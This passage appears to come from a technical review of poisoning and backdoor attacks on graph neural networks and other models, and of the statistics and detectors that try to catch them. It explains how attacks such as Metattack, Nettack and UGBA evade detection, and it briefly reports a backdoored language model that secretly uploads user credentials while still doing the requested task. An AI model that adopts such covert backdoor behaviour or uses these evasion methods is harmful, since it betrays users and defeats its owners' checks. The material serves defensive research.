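All of these attackers wanted normal behaviour to survive. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) set out to do the opposite and make a graph network worse at everything, with few edits. Their method, usually called Metattack, treats the graph as something to optimise:

choose Ĝ to maximise the error of f_θ*(Ĝ), where θ* are the weights that training on Ĝ produces.

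The method is distinctive because the attacker estimates how each possible edit would change the outcome of training, an effect the fixed-model bound ignores. In the experiments, the attacker sees the whole graph and the known labels but not the victim's model, so it uses a simplified network as a stand-in. The edits must stay within a budget, leave no node isolated and barely change the degree distribution.

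The experiments used two citation graphs (Cora-ML and Citeseer) and a network of political blogs (PolBlogs). A tenth of the nodes had labels. The table gives the percentage of the remaining nodes that a graph convolutional network misclassified after training on the altered graph.

| Graph | Edges | No attack | Metattack, 1% of edges | Metattack, 5% | Metattack, 10% | Semi-random edits, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
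| Cora-ML | 7,981 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,757 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 28.9 |
| PolBlogs | 16,714 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 11.2 |

With a 5% budget, Metattack raised the error on Cora-ML by nearly half. On Citeseer, the same budget made the network less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored citations. With a 1% budget, the effect on Cora-ML was within the margin of error, but the error on PolBlogs rose by more than three quarters. The blogs have no features of their own, so the network can use only the links between them.

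The last column comes from a cruder method, which picks edits at random but deletes links only within a class and adds them only between classes. Although this method uses the true class of every node, which Metattack doesn't have, its edits added 1.4 points of error on Cora-ML, while the same number of Metattack edits added 7.9.

Zügner and Günnemann also separated the effect of the altered graph from the effect of retraining. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and gave the altered graph to a network trained on the clean one. Its accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. A network trained on the altered graph did badly even when they gave it the clean graph, so almost all the damage came from the weights it had learned.

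A network with fixed weights can still be vulnerable. With a 10% edge budget, the test-time attack by Gosch and colleagues cut a finished network's accuracy by about 21 points. Both this attack and Metattack did their damage at the stage they targeted, which was the finished network for this attack and training for Metattack.

In collaborative learning, an attacker rarely sees the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann tested a version of their attack with access to only 30% of the nodes and a 10% budget. It raised the error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for the full attack. It had almost no effect on Citeseer.

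Metattack is old for this field, but researchers still use it. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) use it as their representative attack on overall accuracy in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. They also cite the finding by Mujkanovic and colleagues that most defences for graph networks do little or no better than no defence.

### Whether size or aim protects accuracy

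Normal accuracy can stay almost unchanged even when much of the training data is poisoned, so it does not depend on the amount of poison being small. Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples in their main experiment. The smaller of their two models still chose the right command for 88.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 87.7% for a model trained on the clean half alone. The backdoor fired on 99.6% of requests with the trigger and 0.3% of those without it. Researchers also report nearly unchanged accuracy on clean inputs in experiments with backdoors in graphs, which use far less poison.

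Whether an attack leaves normal accuracy unchanged therefore depends mostly on the attacker's aim. Changing half the data to teach a model a narrow rule can leave its normal accuracy unchanged, while changing 5% of the edges in a graph to disrupt training can lower it sharply.

The size of the modification still matters. Keeping it small limits the damage from an attack on overall accuracy, as the rising error rates under Metattack show, and limits the side effects of a backdoor. *RAGLeak* (2026), a study of backdoors in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, varied the poisoned share from 1% to 100%. The attack improved rapidly up to a share of about 20% to 40% and gained little after that, while ordinary performance generally kept falling, most clearly on programming tasks. Chen and colleagues, who edit node features to prepare for a later attack, also see accuracy fall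 as they edit more features. An attacker with a narrow aim therefore has a reason to use only as much poison as the attack needs, but that may be a large share, such as the 40% chosen for the *RAGLeak* experiments.

### What an accuracy check can and cannot show

The attacker cares about normal accuracy because the model's owner measures it. A lender will usually test a credit model on past customers before deploying it, and in federated learning some servers score each update on held-out data. If the model does badly, the lender investigates, retrains it or never deploys it, and the backdoor is useless. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most research assumes that attackers poison 5% of the data or less because they need to avoid alerting the model's builder. A builder who is also the attacker can poison all of the data without this concern.

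A model that passes the check probably works on inputs like those in the test, but passing is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with it. In the earlier example, the lender's clean model got 90% of 1,000 test customers right. Its score on another 1,000 would vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points. If the attacker wants three particular borrowers approved and all three are in the test, the model's score drops by 0.3 points. The lender would need about 40,000 test customers for a difference of 0.3 points to equal two standard errors.

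A larger test helps even less against a backdoor. If one ordinary customer in 100,000 happens to have the trigger, a test on 1,000 customers has about a 1% chance of including such a customer, who would add only one error. Even with an attack success rate of 100%, the test score would almost certainly not change.

The lender also needs to know what score to expect. Researchers can compare each poisoned model with one trained on clean data, but an owner whose data arrived already poisoned cannot. A network trained on Cora-ML after Metattack has altered 5% of the graph's edges is still right 75.5% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the clean graph. Someone who had never seen the clean graph would have no particular reason to expect the higher figure and might blame difficult data, so even an attack on overall accuracy can go unnoticed.

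Training loss is also a poor warning sign of a successful attack. In one group of four runs, Pallakonda and colleagues used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different random seeds. The final losses were within 0.007 of one another, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Measured accuracy also depends on what the test counts as a correct answer. In about 96% of the cases where the smaller main model uploaded the user's credentials, it also ran the command the user had asked for. A test that only looked for the right command would have marked those responses correct. A monitor that inspected each command before execution caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, but it only had to recognise one kind of malicious command.

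## Why fewer modifications are harder to detect in a graph

Checking data for tampering is a statistical test. A defender chooses something to measure, works out the range in which it varies by chance in genuine data, and investigates when it falls outside that range. Fewer modifications usually move the measurement less, so they should be harder to detect. How far this holds depends on whether the defender measures the whole dataset or each item in it.

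### Totals and single items

Suppose the lender computes a suspicion score for each of n customers, such as a measure of how badly their friendships match their spending. On untampered data the scores are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker alters k customers, which raises each of their scores by μ, so the sum of all the scores rises by kμ. By chance alone the sum has a standard deviation of √n. Measured in those units, the attack moves it by

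signal = kμ / √n.

With 10,000 customers, √n is 100. If μ is 1, the signal is 0.5 when the attacker alters 50 customers and 3 when the attacker alters 300. A lender who tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm investigates when the total is more than 1.64 standard deviations above its expected value without an attack. This test detects the attack on 50 customers 13% of the time and the attack on 300 customers 91% of the time.

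The lender could instead look only at the highest score. The highest of 10,000 ordinary scores exceeds 4.4 about 5% of the time, so a cut-off of 4.4 gives the same false-alarm rate. The table shows how often each test would raise an alarm.

| What the attacker does | Test on the total | Test on the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| Shifts 1 customer by 8 | 6% | over 99% |
| Shifts 50 customers by 1 | 13% | 6% |
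| Shifts 100 customers by 2 | 64% | 57% |
| Shifts 300 customers by 1 | 91% | 14% |

Checking the total easily reveals 300 slight changes, even though they are hard to find individually. A single clumsy change barely moves the total but stands out when checked individually. The attack on 50 customers mostly escapes both tests because it makes few changes and each is slight.

The signal also depends on the size of the dataset. If the attacker always alters 0.5% of the customers, the signal rises from 0.5 with 10,000 customers to 5 with a million, which makes the attack easier to detect. If the attacker always alters 50 customers, the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the same range, which makes the attack harder to detect.

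### Signals that are both rare and weak

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied signals that are too few to shift a total and too weak to stand out individually. One application they had in mind was detecting the early use of a biological weapon from slightly raised symptoms in a few places.

The name "higher criticism" comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at every level of significance α up to some limit and keeps the largest excess:

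HC = max over α of √n · (share of items significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Without an attack, about 13.5 of the 10,000 customers would score above 3 by chance, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The attack that shifts 100 customers by 2 raises that count to about 29, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations, whereas the total rises by only 2 standard deviations. The lender does not have to choose the cut-off of 3 in advance, since the formula tries every cut-off. However, more comparisons make a large excess more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold for raising an alarm must be higher.

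Below a certain strength, no test works. Donoho and Jin write the number of altered items as k = n^(1−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r ln n). For β between ½ and 1, a test can reliably detect the alterations in very large datasets only if r exceeds

- β − ½, when β is at most ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above ¾.

They proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary without needing to know k or μ. Below the boundary every method fails.

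For 10,000 customers, the formula gives a limit on μ of about 1.2 when the attacker alters 50 customers, 2.1 for 10 customers and 4.3 for a single customer. These values are rough because the theorem describes what happens as n grows to infinity. They suggest that the attack on 50 customers with μ = 1 is just under the limit, so a cleverer test would not help much. An attacker who alters fewer customers can make each change larger while staying under the limit. With 10 or fewer altered customers, looking at the highest score is in theory as good as any other method.

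The theory assumes that scores are independent and that their chance variation follows a known pattern. A graph satisfies neither assumption well, since one false friendship can change the scores of two customers and all their friends. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests for cases where the chance pattern is unknown but symmetric. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), higher criticism reaches the boundary in many other settings, but it is unclear whether it can be adapted to items with several measurements each. So for graphs, the boundary is a guide to how number and size trade off, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular dataset.

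### False alarms among Cora's edges

An owner who suspects tampering usually wants to know which edges are false. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false edges and 10% of genuine ones. If the attacker adds false edges equal to a share a of the original edges, the fraction of flags that are correct is

0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1).

Cora has 5,278 edges. An attack rate of 2% adds 106 false edges, and the detector flags about 95 of them along with 528 genuine citations, so only 15% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 10%, the attacker adds 528 false edges and the detector flags 475 of them. It still flags 528 genuine citations, so 47% of its flags are correct. If the attacker adds a single edge, fewer than one flag in 500 is correct.

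As with the lender's altered embeddings, the detector is as likely to flag a given false edge in a small attack as in a large one, but finding it takes more checking. At the 2% rate, deleting every flagged edge would remove five genuine citations for every false one the attacker added. For half the flags to be correct at that rate, the detector would have to flag only 1.8% of genuine edges instead of 10%.

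### Nettack's two tests

The usual meaning of "unnoticeable" for graphs comes from Nettack, an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen node. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that limiting the number of changes was not enough to keep an attack hidden, so Nettack makes only changes that also pass two tests, one on edges and one on features.

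The edge test concerns the degree distribution. In many real networks, most nodes have few neighbours and a few have very many, roughly following a power law in which the share of nodes with d neighbours is proportional to d^(−α). The exponent α says how quickly the share falls as d grows. Zügner and colleagues estimate it from the N nodes that have at least d_min neighbours:

α ≈ 1 + N / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) ).

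They then compare two explanations of the original and altered degrees. In one, a single exponent fits both graphs, and in the other, each graph has its own. The test statistic is

Λ = 2 · (log-likelihood with separate exponents − log-likelihood with a shared exponent).

A large Λ means that the graphs probably follow different power laws. A conventional test would flag a difference when Λ exceeds 3.84, which happens 5% of the time when both graphs follow the same power law. Nettack's limit is 0.004, which two samples from the same power law would exceed 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose this limit to represent an inspector who worries far more about missing an attack than about raising a false alarm.

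The limit is less strict than it sounds because an altered graph differs from the original only where the attacker edited it, whereas two independent samples differ at random in every node. By a rough calculation, with 2,000 nodes in the test, α − 1 can move by about 0.2% before Λ reaches 0.004, compared with about 6% under the conventional cut-off. Changes that push the exponent in opposite directions also cancel out, because the test reduces all the degrees to one exponent.

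The feature test prevents odd combinations of words. Zügner and colleagues link two words if they occur together in at least one paper of the original data. If paper u contains the set of words S, adding word i is acceptable when

(1/|S|) · Σ (Eᵢⱼ / dⱼ) > ½ · (1/|S|) · Σ (1/dⱼ),

where both sums run over the words j in S. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of words that j has occurred with. The left side is the probability of reaching word i by starting from a random word of the paper and following one random link. The right side is half the highest value this probability could take.

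Suppose a paper has three words, which have occurred with 10, 50 and 200 other words. The values of 1/d are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005, which add up to 0.125, so a new word needs to score more than half of that, 0.0625. A word that has occurred with only the rarest of the three scores 0.1 and passes, while one that has occurred with only the two more common words scores 0.025 and fails. Having occurred with very common words therefore adds little to a word's score. Removing a word is always acceptable because it creates no new combination.

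In the main experiments, the number of edits allowed for each target was its number of neighbours plus two, so a paper with three neighbours allowed five edits. The researchers attacked 40 correctly classified targets in each of five random splits of the data and retrained the model on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, a graph convolutional network classified 90% of the targets correctly without the attack and 1% with it. When the attacker could edit only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, 67% were still classified correctly.

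The two tests barely weakened the attack but changed its edits. Without the feature test, Nettack added words such as "david" to neural-network papers, though none of those papers had contained them before. With the test, it added words such as "probabilistic", which had already appeared in 25 of them. Without the edge test, the degree distribution moved steadily away from the original.

A budget of degree plus two is generous. In the artificial graphs described earlier, that many false links often changed which class was truly more likely. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) allowed one edit per target in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They also criticised Nettack's choice of targets for including too few well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack, and added some to their own sample. On Cora, Nettack still made a retrained graph convolutional network misclassify 33% of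 the targets, while a network that gives little weight to links between dissimilar nodes misclassified 7%.

Changing one edge out of 5,278 shifts any whole-graph statistic far too little to be detected, so a whole-graph test does almost nothing to hinder an attack on a single target.

### Comparing whole distributions

Later researchers dropped the power law and compared distributions directly with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible degree d, the test takes the share of nodes with at most d neighbours in the original graph and in the altered graph. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares. For two graphs with n nodes each, the usual 5% cut-off is about

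D = 1.36 · √(2/n).

In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) applied this test to the degrees and to the clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbours are connected to each other. They called an attack unnoticeable if it passed both tests, and looked for the largest share of edges each attack could change and still pass.

Structack, their own attack, adds false edges between nodes that have few neighbours, without using features or labels. In the versions that choose nodes by degree, each false edge typically moves two nodes from one neighbour to two. With k false edges, the share of nodes with a single neighbour falls by 2k/n, and setting this equal to the cut-off gives k ≈ 0.96√n. The next table compares this prediction with the results.

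| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Predicted limit, false edges | Largest number that passed | Next number tried, which failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 34 | 33 | 50 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 44 | 36 | 91 |
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 48 | 38 | 50 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 51 | 39 | 59 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 135 | 132 | 177 |

The prediction falls between the last pass and the first failure on all five graphs. PubMed has about eight times as many nodes as Cora, but the attacker can add only about three times as many edges, which follows the square-root rule from the example of the lender's total. As a share of all edges, the limit drops from 0.75% on Cora to 0.3% on PubMed.

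Other attacks could change far more edges before the tests detected them, and those attacks were not the least harmful. The figures below are for Cora.

| Attack | Accuracy after changing 5% of edges | Largest share that passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | – |
| Random added edges | 80.6% | 2.5% |
| Structack, choosing by degree | 78.5–79.0% | 0.75% |
| Metattack | 76.8% | 1% |
| PGD | 75.2% | 7.5% |

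Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the model's own parameters to find damaging edits. At 5%, it reduced accuracy by 8.3 points and passed both tests. Random edges reduced accuracy by 2.9 points and failed. Anyone relying on these tests would have investigated the random edges and accepted the more harmful PGD edits. Adding more edges eventually makes a given attack noticeable, but the number of edits is a poor guide to which of two different attacks is easier to detect.

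A third version of the test looks at homophily. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define a node's homophily as the cosine similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

h_u = cos( X_u , Σ X_j / √(d_j d_u) ), summed over the neighbours j of u.

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if it shifts the distribution of h over all nodes by no more than a chosen distance.

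They designed the measure for attacks that add new nodes. An attacker can give a fake account any features, and the features that do the most damage tend to be unlike those of the target. In their analysis, each round of optimisation made the fake node less similar to its target or left the similarity unchanged. Attacks that added nodes produced a visible cluster of nodes with unusually low homophily, while attacks that only rewired existing nodes changed homophily relatively little. Including homophily in the attacker's objective made the added nodes much harder to pick out.

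Adding nodes does not always lower homophily. In the node-injection experiments of *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the added nodes were real users from other graphs, so the attacker could not invent their features. Homophily did not fall significantly, and for most of the models it rose as the attacker's budget grew. A defender watching for low homophily would therefore have found the larger attacks no more suspicious than the smaller ones.

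All these tests compare an altered graph with the original. An owner who has a trusted original doesn't need a statistical test, because comparing the two graphs directly would list every changed edge. The tests instead approximate the situation of an owner who knows only roughly what the graph should look like. Hussain and colleagues point out that comparing distributions ignores natural growth and is impractical for networks that constantly gain and lose edges. They suggest using models of how graphs grow, or data that record when each edge appeared.

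### What the whole-graph tests overlook

Mujkanovic and colleagues left Nettack's degree test out of their own experiments for three reasons. The degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many that could distinguish two graphs. It describes the whole graph and has no clear connection to the class of any particular node. The test also hardly restricts attackers, since Zügner and Günnemann had found that Metattack worked almost as well with it as without it. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that requiring attacks to pass the test is like adding one more weak defence.

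Their last reason is the most damaging, and Nettack's own results support it. The other two would matter less if passing the test made attacks much weaker. Researchers have still kept using the idea. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) describes Nettack's test as a way to keep changes unnoticeable to detection mechanisms. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) calls its changes unnoticeable because they stay within 5% of the links and because drawings of Cora before and after the attack look similar.

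In a paper at the 2025 data-mining conference KDD, Jo and colleagues tested four whole-graph measures: Nettack's likelihood-ratio test on degrees, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and homophily. They attacked Cora with versions of PGD, using false edges equal to 4% to 20% of the number of original edges. For each measure, they compared the ordinary attack with an adaptive one that took the measure into account when selecting edges.

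The adaptive attacker lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack's effect on accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and it increased slightly for the clustering measure and the likelihood-ratio test. An attacker who knows which statistic the defender uses can therefore keep that statistic almost unchanged while losing very little of the attack's effect.

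In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues added false edges gradually. The scores stayed close to zero until the adaptive attacker had added 5% to 12% of the original number of edges, or roughly 260 to 630 false citations. None of the four measures reached statistical significance at the usual 5% level until the added edges exceeded 10% of the original number.

This seems to contradict Hussain and colleagues, who found that Metattack could change only 1% of Cora's edges without failing a test. The results probably differ because their attackers had not adapted to the tests. Whole-graph tests can catch a few dozen careless edits that all push the distribution the same way, but they are poor at catching several hundred edits by someone who has planned for them. Passing such a test with 5% of edges changed is therefore very little evidence that a competent defender would miss the attack.

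Weak detectors can also make attacks look stealthy. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examined systems that look for malicious connections in computer networks. Four of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset flagged no malicious connections, so an attacker would not have needed to hide them. In some of the others, adding a few ordinary-looking connections around a malicious one concealed it. These changes were made at test time and were not poisoning, but they show that more edits can make detection less likely.

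### Scoring each edge

The alternative that Jo and colleagues propose, HideNSeek, starts from a score for every edge. A model called LEO, for "learnable edge scorer", estimates how likely each pair of nodes is to be genuinely connected. It combines three components:

- a graph neural network that reads the graph as it stands, including any false edges;
- a second graph neural network that first infers a cleaner set of connections and reads those;
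- a direct measure of how close the two nodes are, such as the similarity of their features.

LEO also learns how much weight to give each component for each pair. If a pair's features are uninformative, the model can rely more on the surrounding connections.

LEO trains without labels for false edges, on a graph that may have been altered. It treats the existing edges as genuine and an equal number of randomly chosen unconnected pairs as false. Since the attacker added some of the existing edges in an altered graph, LEO leaves out the lowest-scoring ones in each round of training. This works if false edges fit the general pattern of the graph worse than real ones do.

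HideNSeek's final score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false edge looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The next table gives some results for Metattack at a 10% attack rate. The homophily column describes the untampered graph, and the degree column comes from a simple model that scores edges using only the degrees of the nodes they connect.

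| Graph | Homophily | Feature similarity | Degree | LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.840 | 0.549 | 0.894 |
| Cora-ML | 0.79 | 0.791 | 0.646 | 0.856 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 0.886 | 0.461 | 0.893 |
| Chameleon | 0.24 | 0.554 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| Squirrel | 0.21 | 0.454 | 0.969 | 0.970 |

Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages about those animals. Their linked pages often belong to different classes, and a real link is about as likely as a false one to join pages with little vocabulary in common. Feature similarity is therefore nearly useless for detecting false links, and on Squirrel it does slightly worse than guessing. Papers in a citation graph tend to cite others on similar subjects, so a false link between dissimilar papers stands out.

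Degree shows the opposite pattern, separating false edges from real ones very well on the Wikipedia graphs and poorly on the citation graphs. A defender who tested one rule on one kind of graph could easily choose the wrong rule for another. LEO does well on both kinds, although it barely beats feature similarity on Citeseer and degree on Squirrel. Across five attacks and six graphs, it beat all eleven competing methods in 23 of the 28 cases the researchers could run. Its results were weakest against PGD. On a friendship network from the music site LastFM, it scored 0.853 against that attack, while a simple homophily model scored 0.896.

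Even at an attack rate of 2%, HideNSeek gave a substantial score in cases where the four whole-graph measures were mostly near zero. It was also harder to evade. On the LastFM graph, an adaptive attacker reduced HideNSeek's score by 85% less than it reduced the next-best measure's. That attacker could only change the order in which a fixed set of false edges was added, because building a new attack for every budget took too much computing time. An attacker free to choose different edges might have done better.

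HideNSeek can report a high score for a small attack because the AUROC does not depend on how many edges are false. For the same reason, a high score doesn't mean that an owner could find the false edges without many mistakes. If the scores of false and genuine edges follow two bell curves of equal width, LEO's AUROC of 0.894 on Cora corresponds to catching about 68% of false edges while flagging 10% of genuine ones. At an attack rate of 10%, about 41% of the flagged edges would then be false. At 2%, only 12% would be false, if LEO ranked edges equally well. The imagined detector that catches 90% of false edges while flagging 10% of genuine ones would need an AUROC of about 0.965.

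An owner also cannot calculate HideNSeek's score, because that requires knowing which edges are false, but can get LEO's ranking. Jo and colleagues found that removing the lowest-ranked edges before training made several graph networks more accurate on attacked data, so the ranking can be useful without a clear yes-or-no verdict on the whole graph.

They tried the same approach on features, using a model that learns which words normally occur together to score each word in each paper. They compared it with Nettack's co-occurrence test on Cora. Against feature edits by Metattack, Nettack's test had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.77, while the learned scorer stayed at about 0.94. Against another attack, RWCS, at a 4% attack rate, Nettack's test had an AUROC of only 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the learned scorer reached 0.77.

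Making fewer edits made each one harder to detect for RWCS but not for Metattack. When the edit rate fell from 16% to 4%, the learned scorer's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.77 for RWCS but barely changed for Metattack (0.943 to 0.944). Even with Metattack, a defender would still have had more false alarms for each altered word found at the lower rate.

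## When a few modifications still stand out

An attacker who makes fewer changes usually needs each one to have more effect, which can make the changes easier to detect. Suppose the dishonest social network wants to shift the average that a graph model computes for one customer. The customer has three friends, so the average covers four rows. For simplicity, take a single feature whose genuine values have a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker adds k false friends whose values all differ from the existing average by δ, the new average moves by kδ/(4 + k). Moving it by 1 therefore requires

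δ = (4 + k)/k.

A single false friend must differ by 5, but four false friends need to differ by only 2 each. With 10,000 customers and the cut-off of 4.4 from the earlier example, a check on the highest value would flag the single false friend but miss the group of four.

A model also learns extreme changes faster. In the simple credit model described earlier, the score is w·x + t·z. Let z be the size of the trigger rather than 0 or 1. Each training step changes the weight t in proportion to z, and the score multiplies t by z, so each step raises the score in proportion to z². A trigger of size 10 initially gains 100 times as much per step as a trigger of size 1. An attacker with few poisoned records therefore has a reason to use an extreme trigger, which is the kind that outlier tests are designed to detect. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) describes the same tendency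 in graph networks. A program that designs triggers with no constraint on their appearance tends to produce outliers because models memorise them more easily.

### Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much poison a graph backdoor needs on OGB-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers and about 1.17 million edges. The attacker picks some training papers, attaches a trigger of three fake papers to each, and labels the chosen training papers as one target class.

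The table shows attack success rates for three existing methods. The two versions of SBA use simple handcrafted triggers, while GTA trains a generator to design a separate trigger for each paper.

| Poisoned papers | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

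With 80 poisoned papers, about one in 2,000, SBA hardly ever worked. Clean-task accuracy did not reveal even the largest attacks. It was 65.5% without an attack and 65.1% to 65.6% with 2,400 poisoned papers. In a separate experiment with 160 poisoned papers, accuracy was 65.4% to 65.5% under the same three methods.

Dai and colleagues then tried a simple defence against the attacks that poisoned 2,400 papers. They deleted the 10% of edges whose two papers' features had the lowest cosine similarity. The defence worked best against GTA, the most effective attack, whose success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%. SBA-Gen's fell from 70.8% to 31.2%, and SBA-Samp's from 61.0% to 8.9%. (The starting figures for SBA are about 15 points lower than in the table, although the settings were supposed to be the same.)

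The defence did not need to identify the false edges accurately. The training graph contained roughly 750,000 edges, and pruning deleted about 75,000 of them. Each three-node trigger adds at most four edges, three inside it and one to the poisoned paper, and all the triggers together add fewer than 10,000. More than 85% of the deleted edges were therefore genuine citations. Pruning an untampered graph as a precaution lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2%.

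Pruning only works if the trigger looks different from its surroundings. Dai and colleagues also built their own attack, UGBA, whose triggers resemble the papers they are attached to. With only 160 poisoned papers, compared with 2,400 for GTA, UGBA succeeded on 96.6% of targets without pruning and 93.1% with it. Pruning was less effective against UGBA than against GTA.

### Reconstruction error

Cosine similarity ignores how large the feature values are, so a node with features (1, 2) and a fake node with features (100, 200) count as perfectly similar. According to Zhang and Dai, UGBA exploits this with triggers that have unusually large feature values. Zhang and Dai used a different kind of test to find these triggers.

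An autoencoder is a model that compresses each item into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns the patterns that most of the data share, so it rebuilds typical items well and unusual ones badly. The reconstruction error measures the difference between the original x and the rebuilt version x̂:

error = ‖x − x̂‖².

Suppose genuine customers always spend twice as much on groceries as on fuel, so a plot of the two amounts is a straight line. An autoencoder that keeps one number per customer can record the customer's position along this line. It rebuilds a customer who spends 3 on fuel and 6 on groceries perfectly. A customer who spends 3 on fuel and 1 on groceries is unusual only in the combination of the two amounts. The autoencoder rebuilds this customer as the closest point on the line, (1, 2), so the error is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)², or 5.

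Zhang and Dai used an autoencoder that rebuilds a graph's features and connections. They tested it on PubMed, a graph of medical papers, with 40 poisoned papers and three-node triggers. They filtered out the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| SBA-Gen | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| GTA | 86.6% | 0% |
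| UGBA | 92.3% | 0% |

The attacker added only 120 fake papers, less than 1% of the training graph, yet the filter stopped both strong attacks completely. SBA draws its trigger features from the average and spread of the real data, so its triggers looked ordinary and passed the filter. However, they worked on fewer than a third of the targets. Clean-task accuracy stayed between 84.6% and 85.0% throughout.

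The filter also screened the data at test time, which probably explains much of its success. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, used this type of filter only during training, also with 40 poisoned papers in PubMed. GTA then succeeded on 94.9% of targets and UGBA on 52.3%. A lender that screens its training data but not the new records it receives could get much less protection than the table suggests.

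Effective triggers do not have to be outliers. Zhang and Dai designed an attack, DPGBA, whose triggers resemble normal data closely enough to pass the filter. Its success rate stayed above 90% on all four graphs they tested.

### Traces inside the trained model

Researchers working on images ran into the same problem and looked for signs of poisoning in the trained model's internal representations. These are the vectors that a neural network computes from an input before its final layer chooses a class. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a test that works as follows:

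1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Collect the internal vectors of all examples with the same label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction, remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain.

In the experiments, this removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the network's error rate on images with the trigger was within 1 percentage point of a clean network's. Activation clustering, from 2019, uses the same vectors but sorts each class's examples into groups and looks for a separate group of poisoned ones.

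The number of poisoned examples affects how well the spectral test works. If they make up a share ε of a class and their average lies a distance d from that of the clean examples, the gap adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between the two groups. With d = 6, this is 1.71 when 5% of the class is poisoned but only 0.36 when 1% is. As the share falls, some ordinary difference between examples is more likely to dominate, in which case the test looks in the wrong direction. A very small share can still be enough for the attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack configuration it tried on models of computer code reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

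Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned and clean images form separate groups under many existing attacks. They suggest that the model may learn such a strong response to the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image, or that it may learn a separate rule for poisoned images, like the backdoor rule described earlier. But they showed that this separation is not inevitable. Their own attacks changed only the training data, kept a high success rate and made defences that rely on separation perform poorly.

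The spectral test can fail badly, as an earlier experiment in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shows. The researchers poisoned 100 of the 800 images in a class and used the test to flag the 135 most suspicious. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers ran it on the class they knew was poisoned. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones. The test missed the poisoned images, although they made up an eighth of the class, because their internal vectors in the model differed little from those of the clean images.

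### Detectors based on influence and regularity

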